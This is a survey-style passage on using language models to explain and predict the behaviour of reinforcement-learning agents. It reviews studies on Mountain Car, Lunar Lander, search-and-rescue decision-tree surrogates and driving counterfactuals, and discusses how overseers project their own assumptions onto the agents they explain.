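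In the *uninformative-context test*, the robot had a label, such as "Not a Legible Agent", and the observer couldn't read. The label should have made no difference, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four properties.

In the *conviction test*, the researchers asked each question ten times at a temperature of 2, the setting that makes a model's choice of words most random. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, and GPT-3.5 often gave irrelevant replies. This test is the least informative of the three, because a temperature that high can produce different answers even from a model that clearly favours one of them.

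A follow-up with a real Fetch robot gives a better comparison between the model and people. Twenty new participants watched a video in which the robot picked up a block and stepped to one side. When the researchers blurred the video, 75% chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images received frames from the same video, sampled at four rates. At three of those rates, it answered that the robot was not clearly visible but still judged the motion legible. It initially handled the illegible label without difficulty, but its answers varied when the researchers repeated the question.

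These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-5 showed no sign of confusing its own knowledge with a character's in Yongsatianchot's false-belief tests, so a current model would probably pass the inconsistent-belief test, in which the prompt states that the observer can't see. The harder part of standing in for a person is supplying expectations that the prompt leaves out, such as whether a stranger would be puzzled by a robot tucking its arm. The negotiation experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to that problem, and in it the 2026 models still leaned towards their own priorities.

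### Selecting agents that the overseer finds explicable

Explicable planning picks, from all the plans that work in M_agent, the one with the highest E(π), measured against the observer's expectations. If a language model stands in for the observer, and a developer uses its verdicts to choose between plans or to train a policy, those expectations come from M_overseer, so the chosen plan is by construction the one closest to what the overseer already expected.

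If the same overseer then explains the agent, it will do well, because it can describe what it would have done in the agent's place and the description will fit. But Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan that conforms to the user's expectations needs no explanation. A good score on such plans shows that the agent conforms to the overseer's model, but the overseer could get that score without understanding the agent.

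Suppose there are 100 trained medics like the one in the search and rescue task, and 50 go to victims first while 50 explore first. The overseer expects a medic to go to victims first, and the developer keeps only the medics whose behaviour the overseer finds explicable.

If every victim on the test maps is inside the nearest unexplored room, all 100 medics pass. The overseer says each one is heading for a victim, which is wrong for half of them. Each walk is 2-ambiguous, although nobody designed it to hide anything.

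If the maps do separate the two goals, the 50 explorers fail and the developer discards them. The overseer's explanation is then right about the goal of every remaining medic, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. This helps anyone who wants medics that go to victims. But the accuracy rises because the developer removed the medics the overseer got wrong. The overseer is no better at identifying a medic's goal than before, and would have given the same explanation of the 50 that failed.

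Selection can also remove behaviour the agent needs. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the human's model can only guide planning, because the plans it suggests may be impossible or very inefficient for the robot. Their method therefore considers only plans that work in M_agent. Training on an overseer's approval has no such safeguard when the overseer can't consult M_agent. An overseer that sees no point in Fetch's tuck would mark the robot down for it, and a policy trained on those marks might learn to drive with its arm out, unless the training also included the resulting falls.

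An experimenter testing whether an overseer understands agents should therefore include some that the overseer did not help select. For agents it did help select, the experimenter needs disagreement cases from situations not used in selection.

### Why people may want conformity anyway

Someone who works next to a robot may not care why it moves as it does, as long as they can predict what it will do. Behavior that conforms to their expectations is therefore useful even if no one understands the robot's policy.

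Dragan, Bauman and colleagues measured that value in a mock tea shop. A robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and a person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each of the 18 participants worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only reached the cup without hitting anything, predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated the robot's movement in the direction of the cup.

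When the cups were close together, people identified the right one sooner with predictable motion than with functional motion. Legible motion cut the time by a further 33%, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it than with predictable motion. The time to finish the whole order also fell, but the difference between legible and predictable motion was too small to be statistically reliable, partly because some people looked back to check their guess. Twelve people preferred the legible motion.

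So matching people's expectations helped them, but revealing the goal helped more, even though it took the robot off the path they expected. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also treats the two as separate requirements, because a robot whose goal is obvious can still startle people by replanning abruptly.

The participants' comments also show how readily people project thoughts and intentions onto a robot. The functional motion came from a planner that tries random arm positions until they connect into a path, and the researchers had picked some of its least legible results. The robot was heading for one cup from the start, but one participant thought it "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", and another said it "tricked me". A few rated this program the most intelligent of the three.

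People also tended to rate the legible motion as at least as predictable as the efficient one, and some called it "direct". In an online follow-up, 16 people had no cup to identify and had to imagine the robot's motion before seeing it. They chose the efficient path as the better match to what they had imagined about 70% of the time. Working easily with the robot seems to have convinced the first group that they had expected its motion all along. An overseer could make the same mistake when asked whether it expected a behaviour, so the experimenter should record its prediction before showing it the behaviour.

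## Explaining agents from recorded behaviour in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander

The easiest evidence to collect about an agent is a log of its states, actions and rewards, which anyone who can run the agent can record without examining its policy. But if a language model gets only the log and a description of the task, it has to supply the agent's reasons itself, and it can easily project its own understanding of the task onto the agent.

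### Predicting a car's next move

*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on logs of agents performing seven simulated control tasks, with a total of about 2,000 queries. The agents had learned the tasks through reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error using rewards.

In one of the tasks, Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. At each step, the agent pushes the car left (a = −1), leaves it alone (a = 0) or pushes it right (a = 1). The car's velocity v and position x then change as follows:

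new v = v + 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

The last term in the first line is gravity. Halfway up the hill, at x = 0, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, and the engine can add only 0.001. A car that heads straight for the flag therefore slows down and rolls back, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to build up speed. The agent loses one point per step, and the attempt, called an episode, ends when x reaches 0.5.

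Each prompt described the task, including the equations and the rewards, and then gave the last few steps of the log. Some questions were about what the agent would do next, what it had just done, or whether a proposed action was right. Others were about whether the numbers in the state would go up, go down or stay the same.

In Mountain Car, the better models predicted the next action with over 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm by turning its middle joint, was harder. These are average scores for three of the models:

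| Language model | Mountain Car, next action | Mountain Car, next state | Acrobot, next action | Acrobot, next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 46% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 34% | 45% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 41% | 65% | 0.4% |

Accuracy was also poor in the three tasks with a simulated Fetch arm, where every action consists of four numbers.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for Mountain Car. A good agent pushes the car the same way for many steps in a row, so a program that repeated the agent's last action would also score well.

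The models were much better at predicting actions than at predicting their effects. Llama 3 70B got 87% of the car's next actions right but only 41% of the state changes, even though the equations were in the prompt. Accuracy fell on most measures when the researchers removed the task description but left the log unchanged. Both results suggest that the models relied partly on a general idea of how a sensible agent would play, and that idea belongs to M_overseer.

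Lu and colleagues treat prediction as a key part of understanding an agent. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that research on human decisions should not credit a model with explaining a choice just because it predicted it. A system that predicts a choice and then adds a plausible story could score just as well as one that found the real reason. Wang therefore wants tests such as cases where the proposed reason and its rivals predict different choices.

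### Braking before the flag

At the end of a Mountain Car episode, the agent pushed right at every step until it reached the flag. GPT-3.5 kept predicting more cautious actions, such as a push to the left to avoid overshooting. A longer log corrected some of its mistakes about earlier steps, but made almost no difference to those at the end.

Overshooting does no harm in Mountain Car, because the episode ends when the car reaches the flag. The prompt included that rule, and the agent in the log wasn't slowing down. GPT-3.5 still predicted that the agent would act like a driver trying to stop at the flag, which is a reasonable goal for a real car. The two Llama models also cited overshooting as a risk when they evaluated proposed actions. This is the study's clearest sign of projection. Lu and colleagues attribute it to a preference for safety learned in training, but they did not test that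 explanation.

The researchers also looked for a broader bias towards optimal behaviour. At each of 50 steps in Mountain Car, the language models judged a proposed action, which was sometimes the agent's real action and sometimes a different one. The researchers marked these verdicts in two ways. An automatic check compared them with the agent's real action, while a human reviewer decided whether each verdict was right regardless of that action, since the agent sometimes made mistakes.

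| Language model | Right according to the human reviewer | Right according to the agent's actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% |

GPT-4o's scores are what we would expect from an overseer that judges actions by what an ideal agent would do. But its four-point gap amounts to two of the 50 steps, and the two weakest models show the opposite pattern. The difference between the two kinds of marking was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). With only four pairs of scores, the test could have detected only a large, consistent difference.

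The agent also played well, so its actions differed from an ideal agent's at few of the 50 steps. The verdicts on its mistakes would be more informative than the overall scores.

The prompt also described the agent as "optimally trained" for the task, so a model that assumed perfect play was partly following its instructions. All four models are now more than two years old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes in Mountain Car. The improvement could come from better reading of the logs or from more knowledge of the task.

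### Lunar Lander without its name

Mountain Car and Lunar Lander are standard, publicly documented exercises, so a language model may be able to explain a log from memory. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tried to test for this by disguising the task.

The study covered 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where it has to land a spacecraft upright on a pad. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one that included the documentation, producing 546 explanations. For Lunar Lander, the prompts contained the last 50 steps of the log. Each state was a list of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, two for the craft's angle and rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground.

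For the disguised version, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the eight numbers. The models then explained the 44 landing failures again, producing 132 more explanations. The explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on correctness than with the short prompt, but as well or better on everything else, including helpfulness and coherence. DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored higher on correctness.

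Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think this suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on information about Lunar Lander from their training, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the log. They add that the differences were modest and that the disguise may have been too weak. Two of the eight numbers are always 0 or 1, and a crash still ends with a reward of −100, so a model with detailed information about the task from training might identify it whichever order the numbers are in. Removing the name also removes useful information, because even someone who has never heard of the task would find a failed landing harder to explain without being told it was a landing.

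More fundamentally, the disguise leaves the physics unchanged. A model that recognises the task can still answer correctly from memory, so DeepSeek-R1's improvement doesn't prove that it used the log. A stricter test would keep the task's name but change its physics, for example by swapping the effects of the two side engines. A model that explained the crash from memory would then attribute it to the wrong engine.

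GPT-5 also graded all the explanations, including its own, and it may favour its own writing, so comparisons between the three models are doubtful. Comparing one model's scores with and without the disguise is safer, since any favouritism should affect both. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable, but nobody else checked them. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) avoids using a language model as a judge by computing exact answers about the environment.

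The grades for correctness are also narrower than a measure of faithfulness to the policy, because GPT-5 compared each explanation with a person's explanation of why the landing failed. In one log, the craft tilts from 29 to 118 degrees over the last 50 steps. By the end, the agent is still firing the main engine, even though it is pushing the craft towards the ground. "It tipped over and crashed" correctly describes the failure but doesn't explain why the policy fired the engine. Such angles may have been rare in training, or the policy may have learned to fire the main engine whenever the ground is close, and the log is consistent with both.

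### Why a log cannot settle what an agent wants

More data would help with some of these questions, but not all. Even for a rational agent, behaviour alone never identifies a unique reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational.

They describe a decision-maker by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, so

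p(R) = π.

All of the agent's skills and biases are in p. An observer who sees only π has to work out both p and R. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If the opposite planner also has the opposite reward, the two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In Mountain Car, a rational agent that loses a point per step gets to the flag as fast as it can. So does an anti-rational agent that gains a point per step and always chooses what is worst for its own score. The two agents act alike in every state, whatever the valley's shape, so nobody could tell them apart from a log of their behaviour.

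Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. By this measure, an explanation that treats the agent as rational is about as simple as one that reverses both the planner and the reward, because the reversal adds only a few instructions in any reasonable programming language. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify an ordinary goal and each of the agent's biases.

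Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about inferring what people want, but its proof covers any policy. Since people do manage to interpret each other, the two conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behaviour that observation alone can't supply. An overseer explaining a log needs such assumptions too, and they are part of M_overseer. The overseer therefore has to rely partly on its own model, and its explanation will be right only if the assumptions suit the agent.

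The developers of a trained agent know which reward they used, and the logs in both studies included it. Knowing the reward rules out many strange explanations, but the policy may respond to something else. The Mountain Car policy's only inputs are the car's position and velocity, so it has no information about the flag. If someone moved the flag, the episode would end at a different point, but the policy would choose the same action in each state as before. "It is trying to reach the flag" is a fair summary of the training, but a reader who took it literally would expect the agent to adjust to the flag's new position.

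An observer can learn more from experiments like moving the flag than from a passive log. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but the observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally in all of them. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

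Schwarzer and Schneider (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. It can infer rewards even from clumsy behaviour, without a built-in theory of how agents plan. Its assumptions about planning come from the examples, so it is reliable only for agents that resemble the ones in those examples. An agent with a new kind of training fault might not resemble them.

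### The assumption that others are rational

An overseer may have to assume something. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used two experiments from psychology to investigate what language models assume.

In one study, language models predicted how people had chosen between gambles in 9,831 problems. The researchers compared the predictions with a simple standard of rational choice, which is to pick the option with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so by this standard everyone should prefer it to a certain $5, though many people would take the $5. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that has the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices.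 Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.28, so the reasoning made it predict more rational choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

The other experiment did the reverse and had the models infer preferences from choices, as an explanation of an agent does. The models compared 47 decisions about sweets and judged which showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. For example, someone who chooses one sweet over two others combined probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking because people, like the models, tend to assume that others choose rationally. A reader who shares the overseer's assumption is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

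Later tests gave similar results. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. Perfectly logical players would all pick 0, but real players rarely do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models that stood in for participants in business experiments were also more rational on average than the human participants, although they reproduced the direction of some human biases.

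These experiments all concern people, and a trained agent may be more or less rational than a person. Assuming that an agent is rational is also a different mistake from assuming the wrong goal. GPT-3.5's advice to brake in Mountain Car would be rational for a driver who wanted to stop at the flag. An overseer can make both mistakes at once by taking a goal from its own model of the task and then interpreting every action as a good way to achieve it.

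When an agent has made an error, this habit leads language models to give plausible reasons for it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a workshop audit of an agent working with German energy grid data, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini rationalised objectively wrong actions 80–95% of the time. However, the audit ran only 20 trials per model and used a prompt that encouraged agreement.

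*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested how well language models infer an agent's preferences from the path it takes. With ordinary prompts, no model's answers correlated significantly with the best possible inference. The models did better with a method that had them consider several hypotheses about the agent's preferences and update the probability of each.

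### Three agents with the same task

A longer log can also help, at least when the agents behave very differently. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave GPT-4-turbo written records of 50 episodes for each of seven agents and asked it to summarise each agent's behaviour.

Three of the agents had the same task of unlocking a door. One could see everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of episodes, another could see only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%, and the third acted at random and succeeded in 0%. An overseer that relied only on the task description would have given all three the same summary, so these agents provide cases where the task description and the agents' behaviour support different summaries.

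Six experts in reinforcement learning wrote their own summaries, and the language model's summaries agreed substantially with theirs. In a separate study, people matched summaries to agents at least as well as they did with selected video clips. GPT-4-turbo is older than GPT-4o, so its success here is probably due largely to having whole episodes as evidence, whereas the models in Mountain Car often had only a few steps.

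The differences between these agents were also easy to see. The random agent used all 70 steps in every episode and earned almost nothing. The short-sighted agent's narrow view was visible in the log, which described what each agent could observe. The two trained agents had the same goal and differed only in how well they could pursue it. Agents with different goals are harder to tell apart. In the search and rescue study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 needed rules distilled from the policy to predict the explorer reliably.

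## Giving the language model evidence drawn from the policy

The rules that let GPT-4 predict the explorer come from a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Zhang and colleagues train the tree to imitate the policy as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the agent. GPT-4 then explains each action using the tree's questions and answers.

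### From a policy to a list of conditions

To train the tree, Zhang and colleagues run the policy and record what it does in each state. A tree trained only on those records does badly after its first mistake, because the mistake can lead to states the policy never visits. So they use DAgger, which also collects the states the tree reaches, labels them with the action the policy would take there, and trains the tree again. This requires querying the policy in new states, which a log doesn't allow, although they describe their method as needing only observed states and actions.

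To explain an action, the system follows the tree from its first question to the action, and a template turns each answer into a sentence. In one example from the paper, the engineer is in room (0, 2) and moves east to room (1, 2). The first number counts rooms from the west and the second from the north. The path through the tree has 32 conditions:

- Eleven are about rubble. Rooms (2, 2) and (3, 4) contain some, and nine other rooms don't.
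- Thirteen each name a room that the engineer is not in.
- Five each name a room that the medic is not in.
- Two each name a room with no victim.
- One states that room (0, 3) has been explored.

The first condition is that room (0, 1) has no rubble, and the last is that room (2, 2) has some. The tree then outputs a move east.

A human expert wrote the explanation for this example, and GPT-4 receives it as a model answer. According to the expert, the engineer seems to be looking mainly for rubble, and may be moving east to reach room (2, 2) and clear it. That is a sensible reading, because the list has eleven conditions about rubble and only one about exploration. But the expert doesn't mention that the step east also brings the engineer closer to the rubble in room (3, 4). The list also doesn't show which conditions made a difference to the move. If room (2, 2) had been clear, the decision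 would have followed another branch of the tree, which might also have ended in a move east.

GPT-4's prompt contains a description of the task, a note on what the conditions mean, three example answers, and the conditions and action to be explained, but not the rest of the tree.

### What the conditions changed

The researchers tested the method in the search and rescue task, in a version of Pac-Man, and in BabyAI, where an agent has to find a red ball among other objects. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew each agent's goal and could generate a correct explanation for comparison. Handwritten rules may also be easier to imitate with a tree than a trained network would be.

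Four language models wrote explanations using the tree's conditions, sampled states and actions, or no behavioural evidence. GPT-4o compared the three explanations of each action with the correct one and ranked them. Explanations based on the tree ranked first most often on most measures. One exception was correctness in Pac-Man, where GPT-4's explanations ranked first 40% of the time without behavioural evidence and 32% with the tree.

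In search and rescue, GPT-4 also used each explanation to predict the agent's next action. The tree's advantage in ambiguous states, where it let GPT-4 recognise a Search agent, did not extend to every other kind of state:

| Agent and situation | Next action predicted, with tree | With samples | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, current action achieves the goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
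| Search, goal more than one step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, current action achieves the goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Fixed route | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The result is weak for Rescue agents about to achieve a goal because the conditions relate to the current decision. Once that decision completes the goal, the conditions contain little about what comes next.

The agent on a fixed route ignored victims and rubble. GPT-4 recognised this strategy 80% of the time when given the tree, 5% when given samples, and never when given neither. But it predicted the agent's next move better with samples, because it noticed that the agent kept moving north and south. It still gave the wrong reason for that pattern. A model can therefore predict an agent's moves well while explaining them wrongly, and even a correct explanation can be too vague to support a prediction.

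The tree also helped GPT-4 identify the kind of goal more than the specific goal. In ambiguous states, GPT-4 recognised the Search agent's strategy 90% of the time but named the right room only 35% of the time.

In the first version of the study, Zhang and colleagues counted hallucinations (false statements) in 30 explanations, ten for each of three policies. Explanations based on the tree had the fewest. Those based on samples sometimes had more than those based on no evidence, because GPT-4 made more cautious claims without evidence. The later study found no significant correlation between hallucinations and the accuracy of GPT-4's predictions, so counting hallucinations is a poor way to judge whether the overseer has understood the agent.

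The example answers in the prompts may have made GPT-4's projection look worse than it was. The prompts without a tree included an example in which the engineer goes north while three rooms to the north-west are still unexplored. The paper labels this example as Search, but the human expert, who didn't know the policy, wrote that the engineer was probably heading for the nearest rubble. If the label is right, the expert projected too, and the prompt gave GPT-4 that mistake as an example to follow. The example used with the tree has the same label and also mentions only rubble as the goal, so the expert's mistake probably doesn't explain the tree's advantage.

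### How closely the tree matches the policy

GPT-4's explanation can be faithful to the tree and still be wrong about the agent, because the tree is a further model, M_tree, with its own errors. The usual measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*:

fidelity = share of states in which the tree and the policy choose the same action

Over 5,000 episodes, Zhang and colleagues measured a fidelity of 83–96% for the Search and Rescue agents and 100% for the agents on a fixed route. Fidelity was 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI.

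An average like this can hide a concentration of errors. Suppose a tree matches the policy in 900 of 1,000 states:

| | States | Tree matches policy | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 900 | 860 | 96% |
| Unusual | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If the overseer describes the tree perfectly, a reader who asks about states at random will get an explanation of the wrong action 10% of the time, and one who asks only about unusual states will get one 60% of the time. People tend to ask when an agent does something unexpected, so the rate they experience may be closer to 60%.

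Zhang and colleagues guard against this by giving an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. In the example, the system would give no explanation in 60 of the 100 unusual states. Even in the other 40, the tree might choose the same action as the policy for a different reason. Errors also build up when an explanation involves a goal several steps away. If the errors were independent, a tree with 90% fidelity would match ten actions in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

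Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured how faithful the written explanations themselves were. They summarised the behaviour of trained networks in sentences such as "I do this when the speed is low", turned the sentences back into rules, and checked how often the rules gave the same action as the network. In Mountain Car, the best rules matched the network 93.7% of the time. In Lunar Lander, explanations that described each measurement only as "low" or "high" matched at most 49% of the time on average.

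Their results also include a real case in which an average hid errors. With only two levels, the Mountain Car rules matched 87.9% of the agent's actions, but only 62.7% when each of the three actions counted equally, however often the agent used it. That happens when rules do badly on an action the agent seldom takes. Terra and colleagues also found that leaving the rarest states out of the summaries raised average fidelity from 63.1% to 67.4%. They treat such states as probable outliers, but these may be the states a reader needs explained.

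Their system uses a language model only to interpret the user's question, and fills in a fixed template to answer it. They had tried using three language models to write the answers, but all three left out information and made mistakes in describing the data. The template is less flexible, but it can't add assumptions from M_overseer.

### What readers did with the explanations

Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanations on 29 people, most of them students. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher with explanations based on the tree than with explanations based on samples, the tree's conditions as plain text, or no explanation. Explanations by a human expert did not differ significantly from the tree-based ones, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

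In another task, participants saw what the agent did next and then chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred the tree-based explanations to the plain list of conditions, but did not significantly prefer them to explanations based on samples, which were much worse for prediction. They also preferred the human expert's explanations, which had given no measurable advantage in prediction. An evaluation based only on preference would have missed the tree's main benefit, which was better prediction.

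Preferences also varied between studies. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected 1,106 judgments from 40 people, who preferred explanations based on the tree to those based on samples. About half of the explanations based on samples contained a hallucination, but this did not significantly affect how people judged them. In the later study, whether people reported false statements was not significantly related to whether the explanation contained any.

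The 2023 study also let ten people question GPT-4 for five minutes after reading an explanation. Like GPT-4, many assumed that the agent would clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as it found them. They found the chat helpful when the agent explored first, but when it acted as they had assumed, they found the first explanation sufficient and the chat unhelpful. This is a problem for anyone relying on readers to catch projection, because readers who share the language model's assumption have no reason to ask a follow-up question.

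Another weakness of the chat was that GPT-4 had to guess when people asked what the agent would do if something were different, which they often did. It had only the conditions for the current state, and a different state could lead down another branch of the tree. The researchers could have changed the state and rerun the tree or, better, run the policy.

### Running the policy in a changed situation

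Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS that does run the policy. It connects a language model to a driving simulator containing the cars' policies. The language model has four commands:

- REMOVE takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- ADD puts in a new vehicle with a given start and destination.
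- WHATIF makes a vehicle act differently from a given moment.
- WHAT reports a vehicle's state and action at a given moment.

In one scenario, vehicle 0 moved into the left lane, and a user asked why. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the study, reran the scene but prevented vehicle 1 from merging in front of vehicle 0, and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. Vehicle 0 also had no need to change lanes when vehicle 1 was absent. The results of these interventions come from M_agent, because vehicle 0's own policy determined how it responded.

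Not every what-if question reveals a cause in this way. DeepSeek-V3 also forced vehicle 0 to stay in its lane and found that the vehicle had to slow down. Avoiding that delay is a good reason to change lanes, but the test overrode the policy instead of observing what it would choose. The delay probably influenced the choice, because the cars in this study plan by searching through possible futures, but a trained network might have changed lanes for some other reason.

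The language model can run up to ten such tests and revises its explanation after each one. Because it chooses what to test, its own assumptions still affect the explanation, and it will not discover a cause that it never varies. Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its whole explanation on the result.

The researchers used ten scenarios with up to three questions each. Claude 3.5, which had not written any of the explanations, scored their correctness out of five by comparing them with the researchers' own. It also used the explanations it scored to choose a car's goal and next action from four options. Without an explanation, it chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time.

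| Explainer | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model with AXIS, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the researchers reported the explanation from whichever round Claude had rated highest for correctness and general quality on each question, while the version without AXIS had only one attempt. Each prediction score has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Llama gained most clearly. Without the simulator, its explanations made Claude worse at predicting actions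 than no explanation did.

Claude also rated how satisfying, complete, trustworthy and detailed the explanations seemed. GPT-4.1 and Llama got lower preference ratings with AXIS, although their correctness improved. Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, but a human reader might not want those details.

AXIS therefore uses interventions to collect evidence but not to score the resulting explanations. The same simulator could do both. If an explanation blames vehicle 1 for the lane change, an experimenter can remove vehicle 1 and see whether vehicle 0 still changes lanes. For a fair test, the experimenter should use situations the language model hasn't already tried. This score would be better evidence of faithfulness than preference or prediction, because it checks the claimed cause against the policy.

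### Rewarding explanations that reveal the decision

A developer can also train the overseer on the agent's decisions. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward a language model for explanations that let another reader work out what the agent did. The model sees the events leading up to a decision but not the decision itself, so it can't make up a reason for a known action.

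Another language model then reads the explanation and estimates the probability of each possible decision. Suppose the agent had four options and this model initially gives each a probability of 0.25. If the first sentence of the explanation raises the probability of the agent's real choice to 0.40, that sentence scores 0.15. If the next sentence lowers it to 0.35, that sentence scores -0.05. Because a single language model's estimates are noisy, Yang and colleagues train a separate reward model on estimates from three language models.

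The method was tested on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, among other tasks. GPT-4o inferred the agent's real action from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 58.2% when the explainer had only imitated example explanations, and 64.0% when its rewards came directly from the language-model judges. Some explanations named the action, but hiding those words lowered the figure only to 74.3%.

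This measures prediction, and it shows that the explainer learned something about the agent's choices. In effect, the explainer became another surrogate, harder to inspect than a tree. But the reward doesn't depend on why the agent acted, so a false reason can score as well as the true one. The origin of the reasons is also doubtful, because the explainer first learned from explanations that o1-mini, another language model, wrote to fit decisions it had already seen.

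The paper's other tests include multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. In its worked examples from law and medicine, the "decision" to explain is the correct answer. A language model can do well on such questions by solving them, without learning anything about another agent. The same concern applies to the human evaluation, in which 45 people used explanations of mathematics problems to predict the answer. They were right 89.2% of the time with the new method's explanations and 63.5% with those of the next best method. This suggests that the explanations were good mathematics, but it is little evidence of whether they were faithful to an agent.

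### Summaries that people prefer

A reader may want to know how an agent generally behaves rather than why it took one action. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended their SySLLM summaries to the survival game Crafter, where the record of an episode can be too long for GPT-4-turbo to read at once, so the system summarises the record in parts and then summarises those summaries. To reduce the effect of chance, it generates several versions and keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

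Across the eight agents that human experts also summarised, GPT-4-turbo's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, counting partial matches as half. At least one expert supported about 84% of the points in GPT-4-turbo's summaries, but every expert rejected its claim that an agent frequently checked for walls. The experts had only watched videos of the agents, so the agreement shows that they and GPT-4-turbo interpreted the behaviour similarly, but not that either interpretation was true of the policy.

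The researchers also compared the summaries with videos of important moments in each agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text better reflected the agent's policy. But people asked to identify the right agent did not do significantly better with the text than with a video, although the text made them more confident about one of the agents.

One participant noted that in the video "the agent seems to turn random corners" and that the summary explained why. The records contained the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not its reasons, so GPT-4-turbo must have supplied the explanation. Its summary of an agent that had to cross a room with lava likewise describes the agent as aware of the danger, but the record shows only that the agent avoided the lava. The agent might have learned to avoid anything orange, which an experimenter could test by putting harmless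 orange tiles in its way.

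## Grading explanations against exact answers about the environment

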